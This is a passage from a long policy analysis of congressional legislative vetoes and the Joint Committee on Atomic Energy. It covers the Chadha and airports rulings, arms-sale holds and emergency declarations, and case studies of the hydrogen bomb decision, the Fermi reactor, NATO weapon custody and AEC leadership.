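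It is harder to show that the veto caused all this. Women's organizations, for example, lobbied through Congress and got a requirement that schools and colleges review their own progress in ending sex discrimination, but many of the roughly 9,700 public comments had asked for the same thing. The department responsible for education also negotiated with congressional staff over rights for disabled people, even though Congress had no veto there. A House committee held up pay television for more than a decade using only letters, hearings and threats. Bruff and Gellhorn acknowledged these cases, but argued that committees without a veto usually tried to stop a program, whereas a veto led them to bargain over its details. The officials responsible for Nixon's papers said that they would not have negotiated with the committees without the veto.

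Bargaining succeeded in the oil and education programs, which regulated people outside government, but failed over Nixon's papers and campaign money, where one branch of government was defending its own interests. The sample is small, and Bruff and Gellhorn chose programs with enough activity to study, so the veto may work differently in less active ones. But the pattern suggests that advance review of the executive's own secrets or weapons could end in deadlock more often than review of rules for companies. The Joint Committee may have avoided deadlock largely because it shared the AEC's main goals.

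Supporters of the veto, whose arguments Bruff and Gellhorn summarize, mostly defended its legitimacy. Congress often gives agencies wide power to make rules, and courts had almost stopped limiting such grants. The veto let elected members take back some control after experts and the public had helped shape a specific proposal. Supporters added that the branches already share powers, since presidents can veto bills and senators vote on appointments. A one-chamber veto gave that chamber no more power than it already had to block a bill, and Congress had created each veto by ordinary law. Supporters also expected Congress to use the veto only against the worst rules.

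These arguments do not really answer the complaint about private bargaining. The one about wide powers comes closest, because without a veto unelected officials would often make the same choices alone. But that argument is weaker if congressional staff, who are also unelected, do most of the negotiating. In *Legislative Veto of Administrative Regulations* (September 1977), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, recommended against extending the veto to agency rules in general. Bruff and Gellhorn had originally prepared their study for the Conference.

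The complaint applies somewhat differently to secret technologies. Unlike an education rule, the AEC's decisions to share secrets with allies involved no public process that private bargaining could bypass. But when the technology is secret, the rest of the legislature is even less likely to discover what a committee has traded away. A committee with advance review could keep a written record of every change it asks for and every objection it drops, and let any member of either chamber with the necessary clearance read it.

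## Which forms of advance veto are lawful

Congress could legally restore the Joint Committee's waiting periods today, but it could not give a committee the power to cancel an executive decision. Even both chambers acting together could not cancel one without sending the measure to the president to sign or veto. These limits come mainly from two Supreme Court cases, INS v. Chadha (1983), about a student who overstayed his visa, and Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise (1991), about control of Washington's airports.

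### The student visa case

Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States as a student in 1966 and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. The law let the Attorney General suspend the deportation of people of good character who had lived in the country for seven years and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. In 1974 an immigration judge decided that Chadha qualified. But the Attorney General had to report each suspension to Congress, and either chamber could veto it by passing a resolution.

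The House did nothing for a year and a half. Then, a week before the deadline, Representative Eilberg introduced a resolution against Chadha and five other people. Eilberg told members that the Judiciary Committee had reviewed 340 cases and that these six did not meet the legal test. Members had no printed copy of the resolution and passed it without debate or a recorded vote. The immigration judge then ordered Chadha deported.

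In the Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six of the nine justices that the House's veto was unconstitutional. Burger reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights and duties of Chadha and the Attorney General, who were both outside Congress. Without the veto provision, Congress could have done that only by making a law, if at all. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass a bill and then send it to the president to sign or veto, and the House resolution had met neither requirement.

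The Constitution lets one chamber act alone in a few cases, such as when the House impeaches an official or the Senate confirms one. Burger inferred from these explicit exceptions that there were no others. The convenience of vetoes did not make them constitutional, although Congress had written 295 veto-type procedures into 196 laws between 1932 and 1975.

Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the House had done a court's job by deciding whether six named people met a legal standard, and had done it without giving them a lawyer or a hearing. He would have left other kinds of veto for later cases. Even if the Court one day relaxed the majority's rule, Powell's objection could still apply to a committee that vetoed one company's licence, because the committee would be judging a particular case in much the same way.

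Justice Byron White, in dissent, thought the ruling left Congress with a "Hobson's choice". Congress could try to write laws detailed enough for every situation, which he considered hopeless, or it could give agencies broad power and lose control over how they used it. He listed arms sales and nuclear exports among the fields where Congress had relied on vetoes.

White also pointed out that agencies make rules with the force of law, though neither chamber votes on them. He asked why Congress can't keep a check on that power if it can give it away. Burger answered that an agency has to stay within the law that gave it the power, and that courts can enforce that limit. This answer is reasonable for most regulation but less convincing for a secret weapons program, since few people outside government would know enough to sue.

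Even White's dissent offers little support for committee vetoes. He observed that presidents had generally accepted vetoes by a full chamber in exchange for broad powers, but had regularly denounced committee review.

### The airports case

Congress later tried to keep a veto by giving its holders a different title. In 1986 it agreed to transfer control of Washington's two federal airports, National and Dulles, to a regional authority on the condition that the authority create a Board of Review. The board consisted of nine members of Congress, eight from committees that dealt with transportation, and could veto the authority's budget, bonds, regulations, master plan and choice of chief executive.

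The Justice Department had warned that an earlier version of the board was really a committee of Congress with an unlawful veto. The final law therefore said the members served "in their individual capacities" to represent airport users. Representative Smith, who supported the arrangement, told the House, "We are getting our cake and eating it too."

People living under National's flight paths sued after the authority adopted a plan for a new terminal. In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three. The justices rejected the description of board members as representatives of airport users, noting that members did not have to use the airports but did have to sit on particular congressional committees. They then found the board unlawful whether its power was executive or legislative,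 because Congress could not give executive power to its own members and had to exercise legislative power by passing a law.

The board had never vetoed the plan. The justices let the residents sue anyway, because the authority's directors had "undoubtedly" taken the possibility of a veto into account when they wrote the plan. The Joint Committee often got its way by threat alone, but a committee today could not protect a legal veto from a lawsuit by leaving it unused.

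Congress tried again within six months. It replaced the members of Congress on the board with frequent users of the airports, whom the authority chose from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The new board could only make recommendations, but if the authority rejected one, it had to send its decision to Congress and wait 60 legislative days. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down this version too in *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (1994), finding that the board still acted as an agent of Congress and had too much power.

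The appeals court objected to the board's powers in combination, so it did not settle whether Congress may let a committee trigger a delay. But the decision should worry American drafters who want to copy the British practice of letting a committee request a longer wait. Defining in the law which decisions need the longer wait would be safer. A power to shorten or waive a wait, which the Joint Committee had for some reactor agreements, also looks doubtful, because the committee would be changing what an agency may legally do.

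### What remains of the atomic model

Most of the Joint Committee's other powers would still be lawful. In *Chadha*, the Supreme Court named reporting duties and time limits on authorizations as lawful ways to control agencies. The Court also noted that it had approved a report-and-wait rule in 1941. A committee may still draft bills, since a draft has no legal force.

Having members from both chambers would not make a joint committee's veto lawful, because the Constitution requires each chamber to vote separately. The Congressional Research Service describes the Joint Committee as "almost a unicameral legislature".

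Designers should consider what happens if a court strikes down part of their law. In *Chadha*, the justices removed the veto but left in place the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations. Justice William Rehnquist objected that Congress had never been willing to grant that power without the veto. Under the airports law, if a court stopped the board from working, the authority could no longer take any action that the board was supposed to review. A clause like this prevents the executive from keeping a power without its check, but a drafting mistake could then halt a whole program.

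### Counting the votes

If all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote, a concurrent resolution like the one on the Tarapur uranium needs 218 representatives and 51 senators to pass. A joint resolution that the president vetoes needs 290 representatives and 67 senators to become law. A president can therefore protect a decision with the support of 34 senators, about 6 percent of Congress.

In 1986, President Reagan proposed to sell missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 73 to 22 to block the sale, and the House voted 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him, 66 to 34. Before 1983, the two votes to block the sale would have stopped it. The opponents did win a concession, as Reagan dropped the Stinger missiles, the most controversial part of the package, on the day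 of his veto.

Congress can put the burden on supporters of an action by requiring a law that approves it. The executive then can't act until both chambers vote yes and the president signs, so a majority against the action in either chamber is enough to stop it. Under the Senate's usual rules, 41 senators could also prevent a vote by refusing to end debate. A statute that requires approval should therefore guarantee a vote by a fixed date, unless its drafters want a minority to be able to block approval.

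The table shows how many members it takes to stop an action the president supports, assuming all members vote and the vice president breaks Senate ties in the president's favor.

| Method | Members needed to stop the action | Lawful today? |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by an 18-member committee | 10 committee members | No |
| Veto by one chamber | 218 representatives or 51 senators | No |
| Concurrent resolution | 218 representatives and 51 senators | No |
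| Joint resolution of disapproval | 290 representatives and 67 senators | Yes |
| Required law of approval | 218 representatives or 51 senators voting no | Yes |
| Informal hold by a committee leader | 1 | Yes, but the executive can ignore it |

If an executive action can take effect only after the legislature passes a law approving it, either chamber can block the action by not passing the law. Each chamber had the same blocking power under the one-chamber veto that the Court struck down, but there the action went ahead unless a chamber voted against it.

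### The 2026 tariff ruling

The same arithmetic makes it hard for Congress to take back a power it has given away. For example, John Vecchione noted on the lawyers' podcast Unwritten Law that Congress had included a legislative veto in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act but lost it because of *Chadha*. Congress now needs a new law to withdraw a power that a president is using under the act, and the president can veto that law.

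President Trump used the act to impose tariffs, and importers challenged them. The Supreme Court decided the case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, on February 20, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the act does not authorize any tariffs.

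Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that power is hard for Congress to take back once granted, because the president who receives it can also veto attempts to recover it (Amar, 2026, *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*). He concluded that courts should be very wary of broad grants. Amar finds this compelling, but he is hardly neutral, since he made the same argument in a brief in the case. Lawfare reports that Gorsuch called his position "pro Congress".

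The legislative veto is still unavailable after the ruling, but its loss may matter less if courts refuse to read major powers into vague language. That protection depends on someone being able to sue. Unlike importers, who know when a tariff has harmed them, people put at risk by a secret weapons decision may never find out about it.

An expiry date is more reliable. If a power lapses after two years, the president needs Congress to renew it, and either chamber can refuse. James Madison predicted in 1787, in a remark the Supreme Court quoted in *Chadha*, that legislators would limit how long laws lasted in doubtful cases, so that the laws would require "renewal instead of repeal".

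### Ranking the lawful substitutes

**Approval by law** is the strongest substitute, but Congress can use it only for a small number of decisions. Before 1940, for example, Congress had to pass a separate bill for each person it wanted to save from deportation. In 1937 a representative complained that the House had spent five and a half hours on four such bills without settling any of them. In 1948 Congress required both chambers to approve every suspension of deportation. A year later the House Judiciary Committee called the system "not workable", because the Attorney General submitted thousands of cases a year. Approval by law would suit a decision such as the first transfer of a weapon design to another country, but not routine licences.

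**Report-and-wait with fast-track disapproval** comes second. "Fast-track" means that special rules let opponents get a vote before the waiting period ends. For arms sales, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee has ten days to report a resolution of disapproval, after which any senator who supports the resolution can ask the full Senate to take it away from the committee. For government-to-government sales to close allies, a senator can do so after five days. The rules also limit debate.

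The House has no similar way to discharge a resolution from its Foreign Affairs Committee, so the committee can block one by not acting on it. The waiting period for arms sales also keeps running during recesses. A new law could fix both weaknesses, but opponents would still need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override a veto. Congress has never blocked an arms sale through a joint resolution of disapproval. As with Tarapur, the main benefit of the procedure is that the executive must defend its plan in public.

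**Spending conditions** rank third because they do little to check decisions that require little money. But for an expensive project, they can be stronger than fast-track disapproval, since either chamber can block the next year's funding. Congress may withhold money until an agency delivers a report or Congress passes another law, but not until a committee agrees.

**Informal committee consent** has no legal force, which makes it the weakest form of veto in law but also makes it lawful. Under *Chadha*, a committee cannot bind the executive, but officials remain free to comply with a committee's wishes. Committees still approve many transfers of money between programs this way. In practice, informal consent can stop more than a joint resolution does, as long as the executive respects it.

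### Arms sales and the limits of informal consent

Before the State Department formally notifies Congress of a major arms sale, it tells the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs committees about the sale in confidence. No law requires this practice, which began with a promise in a Defense Department letter of February 1976. Since 2012 the State Department has used a system called tiered review, which gives the committees 20 to 40 days' warning before the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer. After the formal notice, the law requires a wait of 30 days for sales to most countries, or 15 days for sales to NATO members and a few other allies.

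The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* explains that the chair or ranking member of either committee can object during this early review. The executive has traditionally dealt with the objection, which members call a hold, before sending the formal notice. This gives four people, two of them from the minority party in their chamber, more practical power over a sale than a simple majority of both chambers.

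Officials had reason to cooperate because they could settle a dispute in private without embarrassing the buyer, and because the same committees write laws the State Department cares about. Congressional pressure could also change a sale without blocking it. In 2016, for example, members objected to using American aid to pay for eight F-16 fighters for Pakistan. An attempt to force a vote on blocking the sale failed, but the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and Pakistan did not accept the offer before it expired.

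The executive can ignore a hold and send the formal notice anyway, though Congress still gets the legal waiting period. The Trump administration did this twice in 2025, according to the Stimson Center. In February it bypassed a hold on weapons for Israel, and it later bypassed one that Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had placed on sales to the United Arab Emirates.

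The other way is to declare an emergency, which removes the legal waiting period as well. In 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used an emergency declaration for 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Congress passed three resolutions against some of the transfers, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The Biden administration used emergency declarations for Ukraine in 2022 and 2024, and twice for Israel in December 2023. The Stimson Center's *Emergency Declaration for Arms Transfers to Israel* criticized the Biden administration for bypassing Congress as concern about American military support for Israel grew.

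Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared an emergency to sell Israel bombs and bulldozers in February 2025. In March 2026 he did so to sell Israel more bombs, then on a single day for four sales to the United Arab Emirates and one each to Jordan and Kuwait. Some emergencies were easier to defend than others, since Ukraine, for instance, was fighting off an invasion. But the Secretary of State decides what counts as an emergency and only has to give Congress a written justification.

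These cases probably make informal consent look weaker than it is, because holds usually become public only when they are bypassed. Still, a committee can't rely on custom when it opposes something the president badly wants, which is when it most needs a veto.

A new law could keep the early private review and limit the emergency exception. For example, an emergency approval could cover only what the executive has to deliver within thirty days, and the rest of the sale would need a law approving it. The executive could then respond to a real crisis without using it to complete the whole sale. This limit would not help if the first delivery did the damage, as with a secret design that the buyer could copy immediately.

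### A committee to approve the first use of nuclear weapons

The most ambitious committee veto was proposed by Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists. He wanted to require the president to get a congressional committee's consent before using nuclear weapons first, meaning before an enemy had. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* cites a 1987 chapter by Stone on the situations such a law might cover.

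A small committee with access to secrets might be able to decide in hours, whereas a full debate in both chambers during a war would be slow and could reveal the plan to the enemy. Requiring the committee's consent would also prevent one person from starting a nuclear war alone.

A binding version of the proposal almost certainly fails under *Chadha*, because a committee that could refuse consent would control, without a vote of either chamber, what the president and the armed forces may legally do. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but does not include this among the cases in which one chamber may act alone, let alone a committee. This weakens the argument supporters could make that Congress may choose to exercise the power through a committee. In the airports case, the Supreme Court also stated that Congress may not delegate its power to legislate to its own members.

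The president's role as commander in chief would still pose a problem even if Congress found a lawful way to give or refuse consent. According to an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the two branches share the power to use force, even where nuclear weapons are involved, and the president has long had the power to "repel sudden attacks". Courts often use a framework from a 1952 case about the seizure of steel mills, under which the president's authority is strongest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when Congress has forbidden it.

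A ban on first use would therefore put the president in a weak, though not necessarily hopeless, legal position. Retaliation would raise no difficulty, because Stone's rule would not cover it. The hardest case is a strike on an enemy who seems about to launch. This would be a first use, but a president could plausibly call it repelling an attack. The decision might also have to be made in minutes, too quickly for even a committee to act.

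Some opponents of presidential first use would reject the committee for the opposite reason. The 1988 Los Angeles Times opinion article *President Isn't Empowered to Use Nukes First* argued that the Constitution gives Congress as a whole control over entering a war. On this view, a small committee has no more right than a president to expose the country to nuclear retaliation.

Congress could avoid the committee problem by forbidding the first use of nuclear weapons unless it has passed a law allowing such use. Members introduced similar bills in 2017 that would have required a declaration of war before first use. According to *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*, a law review article, a congressional committee then held the first hearing in over forty years on limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons. Its members could not agree on what to do, and the president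 kept the power to order a launch alone.

Stone's committee could lawfully have a right to be consulted instead of a veto. Congress could forbid the first use of nuclear weapons unless it passed a law approving it, and require the president to consult the committee before asking for that law. The committee could then prepare the full chambers to vote quickly. A president might still ignore the ban, and a court would be unlikely to rule before the weapons were launched. The law would have its main effect earlier, on the officers who plan for nuclear war and would have to decide whether a launch order was lawful.

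## Testing the atomic committee's effect on executive decisions

Most of the Joint Committee's powers would still be lawful, but that does not show that they worked, and the committee's reputation is poor evidence either way. The Congressional Research Service quotes one observer who credited the committee with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals, and almost all of the country's progress in civilian nuclear power. Some claims like these can be checked against declassified documents and official histories.

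### Five questions to ask about a decision

To find out whether a committee changed an executive decision, ask:

1. What was the executive deciding?
2. What did it want before the committee acted?
3. Which power did the committee use?
4. What did the executive then do differently?
5. Did safety or control improve?

What the executive wanted beforehand is usually the hardest thing to establish. If an agency already agreed with the committee, the committee deserves little credit for the result. The best evidence is a document that officials wrote for each other before the decision. Claims by the committee's members and staff are weaker evidence, especially if made years later.

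Asking which power the committee used helps separate the effect of its special powers from the effect of letters, speeches and threats, which any committee can use. Whether the committee improved safety is a separate question, because it can change a decision in a way that puts everyone in more danger.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Several American scientists then pressed for a hydrogen bomb, the "Super", which the AEC expected to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the AEC's scientific advisers, met on October 29 and 30 to consider the AEC's program. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, reports that the advisers thought a determined effort would probably produce the hydrogen bomb within five years.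 They unanimously opposed an all-out effort, and six of them called the bomb "a weapon of genocide".

The executive was divided over whether to build the hydrogen bomb. *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), a memorandum to Truman, gives the views of the AEC's five commissioners. Three, including the chairman, Lilienthal, opposed developing the bomb at that time. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controls first, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States should get the weapon before the Soviets did, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*.

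The Joint Committee's only special power at this stage was its right to information, which it used quickly. The AEC discussed the advisers' report with Senator McMahon, the committee's chairman, the day after the advisers finished it. Committee members had just visited Los Alamos, where the physicist Edward Teller, a leading supporter of the bomb, impressed them. Teller then met McMahon in Washington, although someone who had helped draft the report suggested that he stay away.

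McMahon attacked the advisers' reasoning in a long letter to Truman, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*. The advisers had said that the Super was uniquely terrible but also that ordinary atomic bombs could do its military work, and McMahon thought these claims were inconsistent. He calculated that matching one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would take about 143 ordinary bombs. He wrote that catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviets built the Super first.

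There is good evidence that the committee hastened the decision. In their memorandum, the commissioners explained why Truman needed to decide early, and they began with the committee. Its members had returned from the laboratories enthusiastic, McMahon planned a special closed meeting within weeks, and they thought the committee would probably act. The commissioners disagreed about the bomb, but all concluded that a public debate was coming and that Truman should speak first.

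It is less clear that the committee changed what Truman decided. On November 7 he told Lilienthal, who was resigning, that he wanted a new chairman who would not let the Joint Committee or the military run away with the project. He was evidently aware of the pressure, but may not have given in to it. On January 31, 1950, he directed the AEC to find out whether the weapon was feasible. His letter to Lilienthal, preserved as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), cites a report by a special committee of the National Security Council and doesn't credit Congress. Presidents rarely admit to yielding to Congress, so the omission is weak evidence that the committee had no influence. But the Joint Chiefs were also pressing for the bomb, and Truman might well have made the same decision without McMahon.

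The New York Review of Books reports that Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March. McMahon had also wanted him to explain the bomb to the United Nations, hoping that public horror would push the Soviets to accept international control. Truman did much less, telling the public in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons".

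The committee probably sped up a decision to build more weapons, and there is no sign that control improved. Even the commissioners who were open to building the bomb agreed that it would intensify the arms race. McMahon replied that coming second would be worse, a claim nobody can test.

### The Fermi reactor, 1956 to 1957

In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie near Detroit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts created in 1953 to advise the AEC on safety, reported that it had too little information to be confident that the reactor could run safely there. The AEC kept the report from the public and granted a construction permit that August. The companies still had to resolve the safety questions before getting an operating license.

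The AEC wanted private companies to build reactors, and its officials seem to have worried about public pressure against this reactor. When Senator Anderson, who then chaired the Joint Committee, sought the report, the AEC asked him to treat it as "administratively confidential". He sent the report back. If he had accepted the condition, he would have known what the experts thought but could not have told the people of Detroit. A committee's right to information is much less useful if the agency can decide whom the committee may tell.

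Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which mainly limited what reactor operators would have to pay after an accident but also gave the safeguards panel a permanent basis in law. The panel had to review applications for power reactors. The AEC had to publish the panel's reports, except for secret material, and hold a public hearing before licensing a power reactor. The nuclear industry badly wanted the limit on liability, which probably made the safety provisions easier to pass.

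Any committee with the right to draft bills could have written these provisions, though the Joint Committee's exclusive jurisdiction probably helped.

The law did not stop the Fermi reactor. Labor unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. In October 1962 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) considered an application to run the reactor at very low power, up to one megawatt of heat. Some of the reactor's fuel melted on October 5, 1966. More than three years later, according to the panel's *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969), it was still reviewing preparations to restart the reactor. The accident shows that the panel's doubts in 1956 were worth hearing, but it does not prove the panel right, because the panel had said only that it lacked information.

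The law had more effect on later reactors. For example, *City of Piqua, Ohio, Power Reactor Project*, an AEC licensing decision about a reactor in a small city, openly discusses the panel's report of July 25, 1959. Three years earlier the AEC had tried to keep such a report confidential.

This is the clearest case of the committee restraining the AEC. The law came only a year after the dispute, Anderson was central to both, and the law dealt directly with what the AEC had done. But publication only gave critics better arguments, and the AEC could still license a reactor over their objections. It is harder to establish whether later reactors were safer as a result.

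### American weapons at NATO bases, 1960 to 1962

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. American law required the United States to keep custody of them until fighting began. In practice, allied fighter-bombers stood ready with American bombs on board. The military wanted the weapons available quickly, partly because front-line troops might be overrun while waiting for permission to fire.

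The Joint Committee discussed custody with officials in a closed session on February 2, 1960. James Ramey, who was the committee's executive director, recalls in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control Of Atomic Energy* that a well-informed story appeared in a New York newspaper the next morning. President Eisenhower discussed the problem publicly later that morning, and Anderson felt obliged to issue a statement in the afternoon.

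The State Department expected the committee to question its officials about custody, so it tried to look into the problem before the committee had inspected anything itself. The department sent someone to see typical bases, but he got only as far as Paris because General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, objected to an inspection by the United States alone.

In November and December 1960, five members of the Joint Committee, led by Representative Chet Holifield, managed to inspect the bases. They visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. An AEC commissioner went with them, and consultants from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories took part in the study.

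On February 15, 1961, less than a month after President Kennedy took office, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) sent him a summary of the members' report. In his covering letter, Holifield called the custody system "fictional" and warned of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion, singling out the missile bases in Italy and Turkey. The members also complained that the Defense Department had failed to give the committee adequate information, as the law required, and had made arrangements with allies outside the procedures in the Atomic Energy Act.

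The right to information had therefore partly failed, and members made up for this by going to see for themselves. Experts whom the law let the committee borrow from the laboratories helped them understand what they saw. The committee could also bargain over a nuclear weapons agreement with Italy, which Eisenhower had approved in November 1960. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy announced a hearing on the agreement in March 1961, and officials preparing to meet the committee had to deal with the agreement and the custody report together.

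The members' most important recommendation was to fit the weapons with electronic locks, called permissive links, which stop a weapon from working until someone with authority releases it. The committee had asked two weapons scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into the idea in 1960. Holifield later discussed it with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In June 1962 Kennedy issued an order on permissive links for NATO's nuclear weapons. The order appears in *The U S Nuclear Presence*, a briefing that OpEdNews republished from the National Security Archive, a research group.

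The committee doesn't deserve all the credit for the locks. Kennedy had ordered a review of NATO policy before he received the report, and the scientists who studied the locks worked for the government's own laboratories, so someone else might well have proposed them to him. But the documents show that the committee studied the locks, recommended them and pressed the military about them before Kennedy's order. Most likely, it brought a neglected problem and a practical solution to a new president who was ready to listen.

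The locks improved control of the weapons by making it harder for anyone who seized one to use it. But the committee did not persuade the executive to wait until they were in place. On May 1, 1962, a month before the order, officials told Holifield and other senior members that Kennedy had decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces, according to *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962). The committee also questioned whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied aircraft, OpEdNews recounts.

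### The confirmation of John McCone, 1958

Eisenhower chose John McCone, a California businessman, to succeed Lewis Strauss at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Congressional Research Service dates Strauss's departure to late 1958, but the AEC's *Meeting #1386, 26 June 1958* (1958) records his announcement that the meeting would be his last as chairman. The Joint Committee's senators held McCone's public hearing on July 2. They were using the Senate's ordinary power over nominations mainly to restore one of the committee's special powers, the right to information, which Strauss had disputed.

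In the published transcript of that hearing (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1958), McCone's assurances that he would run the AEC as members wanted are less sweeping. He agreed that he had to keep the committee fully informed and offered to work out ground rules for doing so. He accepted that all five commissioners should have equal access to information. Anderson and Holifield warned him against also serving as the president's adviser, as Strauss had done. McCone replied that nobody had asked him to and that he did not expect the question to arise.

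He made no commitment on nuclear tests, plutonium production or particular reactors. If he promised to follow the committee's policies, he must have done so in private or in the closed hearings that the Congressional Research Service mentions.

Members gave specific reasons for wanting these promises. Holifield said that Strauss had used his position as adviser to get the president to reverse the other commissioners when they outvoted him. Anderson complained about a transfer of nuclear secrets to Britain. Talks had gone on for months before the committee heard of them. The committee then had thirty days to review the transfer and tried to check British security, but the thirty days ended before it got an answer. The transfer went ahead even though the committee had unanimously asked for careful consideration.

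The hearing had one small, easily verified effect. McCone owned stock in Dow Chemical and Tennessee Gas Transmission, which both did business with the AEC. Justice Department lawyers had concluded that he could keep his stock, but he offered to sell these shares if the committee thought he should. After hearing from the senators, he agreed to sell them before taking office.

The better relations that followed are harder to credit to the hearing. McCone tried to improve them himself, as the Eisenhower Library's *McCone John Papers* notes, and may have been more willing than Strauss to share information. He had also watched the committee fight Strauss for years, and probably learned more from that than from two hours of questions.

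The promises did not settle arguments about policy either. Time's *Atomic Energy* reports that McCone later told the committee that the reactor program of the past five years had been good, and Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee answered that it had "failed miserably". The committee got better access to the AEC, but the record contains no evidence linking the confirmation to safer weapons or reactors.

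### Dixy Lee Ray's reorganization, 1973

President Nixon named Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist, chairman of the AEC on February 6, 1973, according to Physics Today's *Ray appointed chairman of AEC*. By late May she had made several changes to the agency's staff organization, including moving reactor safety research out of the division that developed reactors and into its own division.

The Joint Committee had insisted on having the final say over such reorganizations, but Ray did not ask for its consent, and the reorganization stood. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members and staff were annoyed that she had not consulted them, while others admired her leadership. The service also quotes a 1975 memorandum, which concluded that the committee almost always won when it was united, but that a chairman with enough support among the commissioners could prevail when it was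 split.

That is plausible, but the committee's legal position was also weak. Its say over the AEC's staff rested on custom, like the holds that members of Congress place on arms sales. Ray did not have to file a plan and wait. The committee could have punished her in the next authorization bill, but it would have needed a majority.

The political climate also helped Ray. By 1973 critics were attacking the AEC for promoting the same industry it regulated, and separating safety research from reactor development partly addressed that criticism. Members who tried to reverse the change would have had to defend the old arrangement in public, which might have made even a united committee hesitate.

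The reorganization made safety research more independent, at least on paper. In this case the executive made the change that favored safety. If Ray had respected the committee's custom, that could have kept her from making it.

### Restraint and expansion

The committee restrained the executive on the Fermi reactor and the NATO weapons, both times by changing the rules or the equipment while letting the activity continue. But it pushed the executive to build more in the case of the hydrogen bomb.

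The committee also pushed the executive to do more on projects other than the hydrogen bomb. At McCone's hearing in 1958, Anderson mentioned that the committee was about to report an authorization bill that included $145 million for a reactor to produce plutonium. The AEC had asked the president's budget office for $120 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, from 1957 the committee used authorization bills to start projects that the executive opposed and refused to accept the president's budget ceilings. Green and Rosenthal thought the country would almost certainly have spent much less on atomic energy if ordinary committees had been in charge.

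The committee therefore appears to have used its power over spending mostly to promote expansion. In the two cases of restraint, members relied on information, inspection and drafting a general law. The yearly bill may still have helped by giving the AEC and the military a reason to listen, but none of the documents mention a threat to cut money.

Both cases of restraint also began when the executive kept something from the committee. Anderson wanted a safety report that the AEC was trying to keep confidential, and Holifield's group complained that the Defense Department had not told it enough about NATO. Members may have fought hardest when officials challenged the committee's right to know, so a new committee should plan to inspect some programs even when its relations with the executive are good.

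### What the cases cannot show

There was only one Joint Committee, and nobody can observe how these decisions would have gone without it. The Armed Services committees might have inspected the NATO bases instead, and another committee might have written the 1957 safety provisions. The committee's own history allows a partial comparison. The AEC had to keep it informed from 1946, but the Defense Department did not have to until 1954, so a researcher could compare how much the committee learned from each before and after 1954. The comparison would be rough because the weapons and the people also changed.

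The records are also biased toward the committee. Holifield's letter and Ramey's account come from people who led the committee or worked for it and had good reason to describe its successes. When the committee did not object to a dangerous plan, there was often little record beyond a filed notice. These five cases became well known because people argued about them, so they cannot show how often the committee made a difference.

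A fairer test would start with every decision of one type. For example, a handbook by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) lists the committee's reports on agreements for cooperation with other countries. A researcher could compare the drafts and final texts of all these agreements, including the routine ones. This comparison would still miss anything that remains secret and any plans that officials dropped because they expected the committee to object.

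| Case | What was the executive deciding? | What did it want before? | Which power did the committee use? | What changed? | Did safety or control improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950 | Whether to develop the weapon | It was divided: three of five AEC commissioners opposed development at that time, and the Joint Chiefs favored it | Right to information, plus political pressure | Truman faced pressure to decide sooner; he might have made the same choice anyway | No sign of it; the committee pushed for expansion |
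| Fermi reactor, 1956 to 1957 | Whether to permit construction, and whether to publish a critical safety report | To allow construction and keep the report confidential | Right to information, then a new law | The permit stood, but later reactors needed published safety reports and public hearings | Public scrutiny improved; the effect on safety is uncertain |
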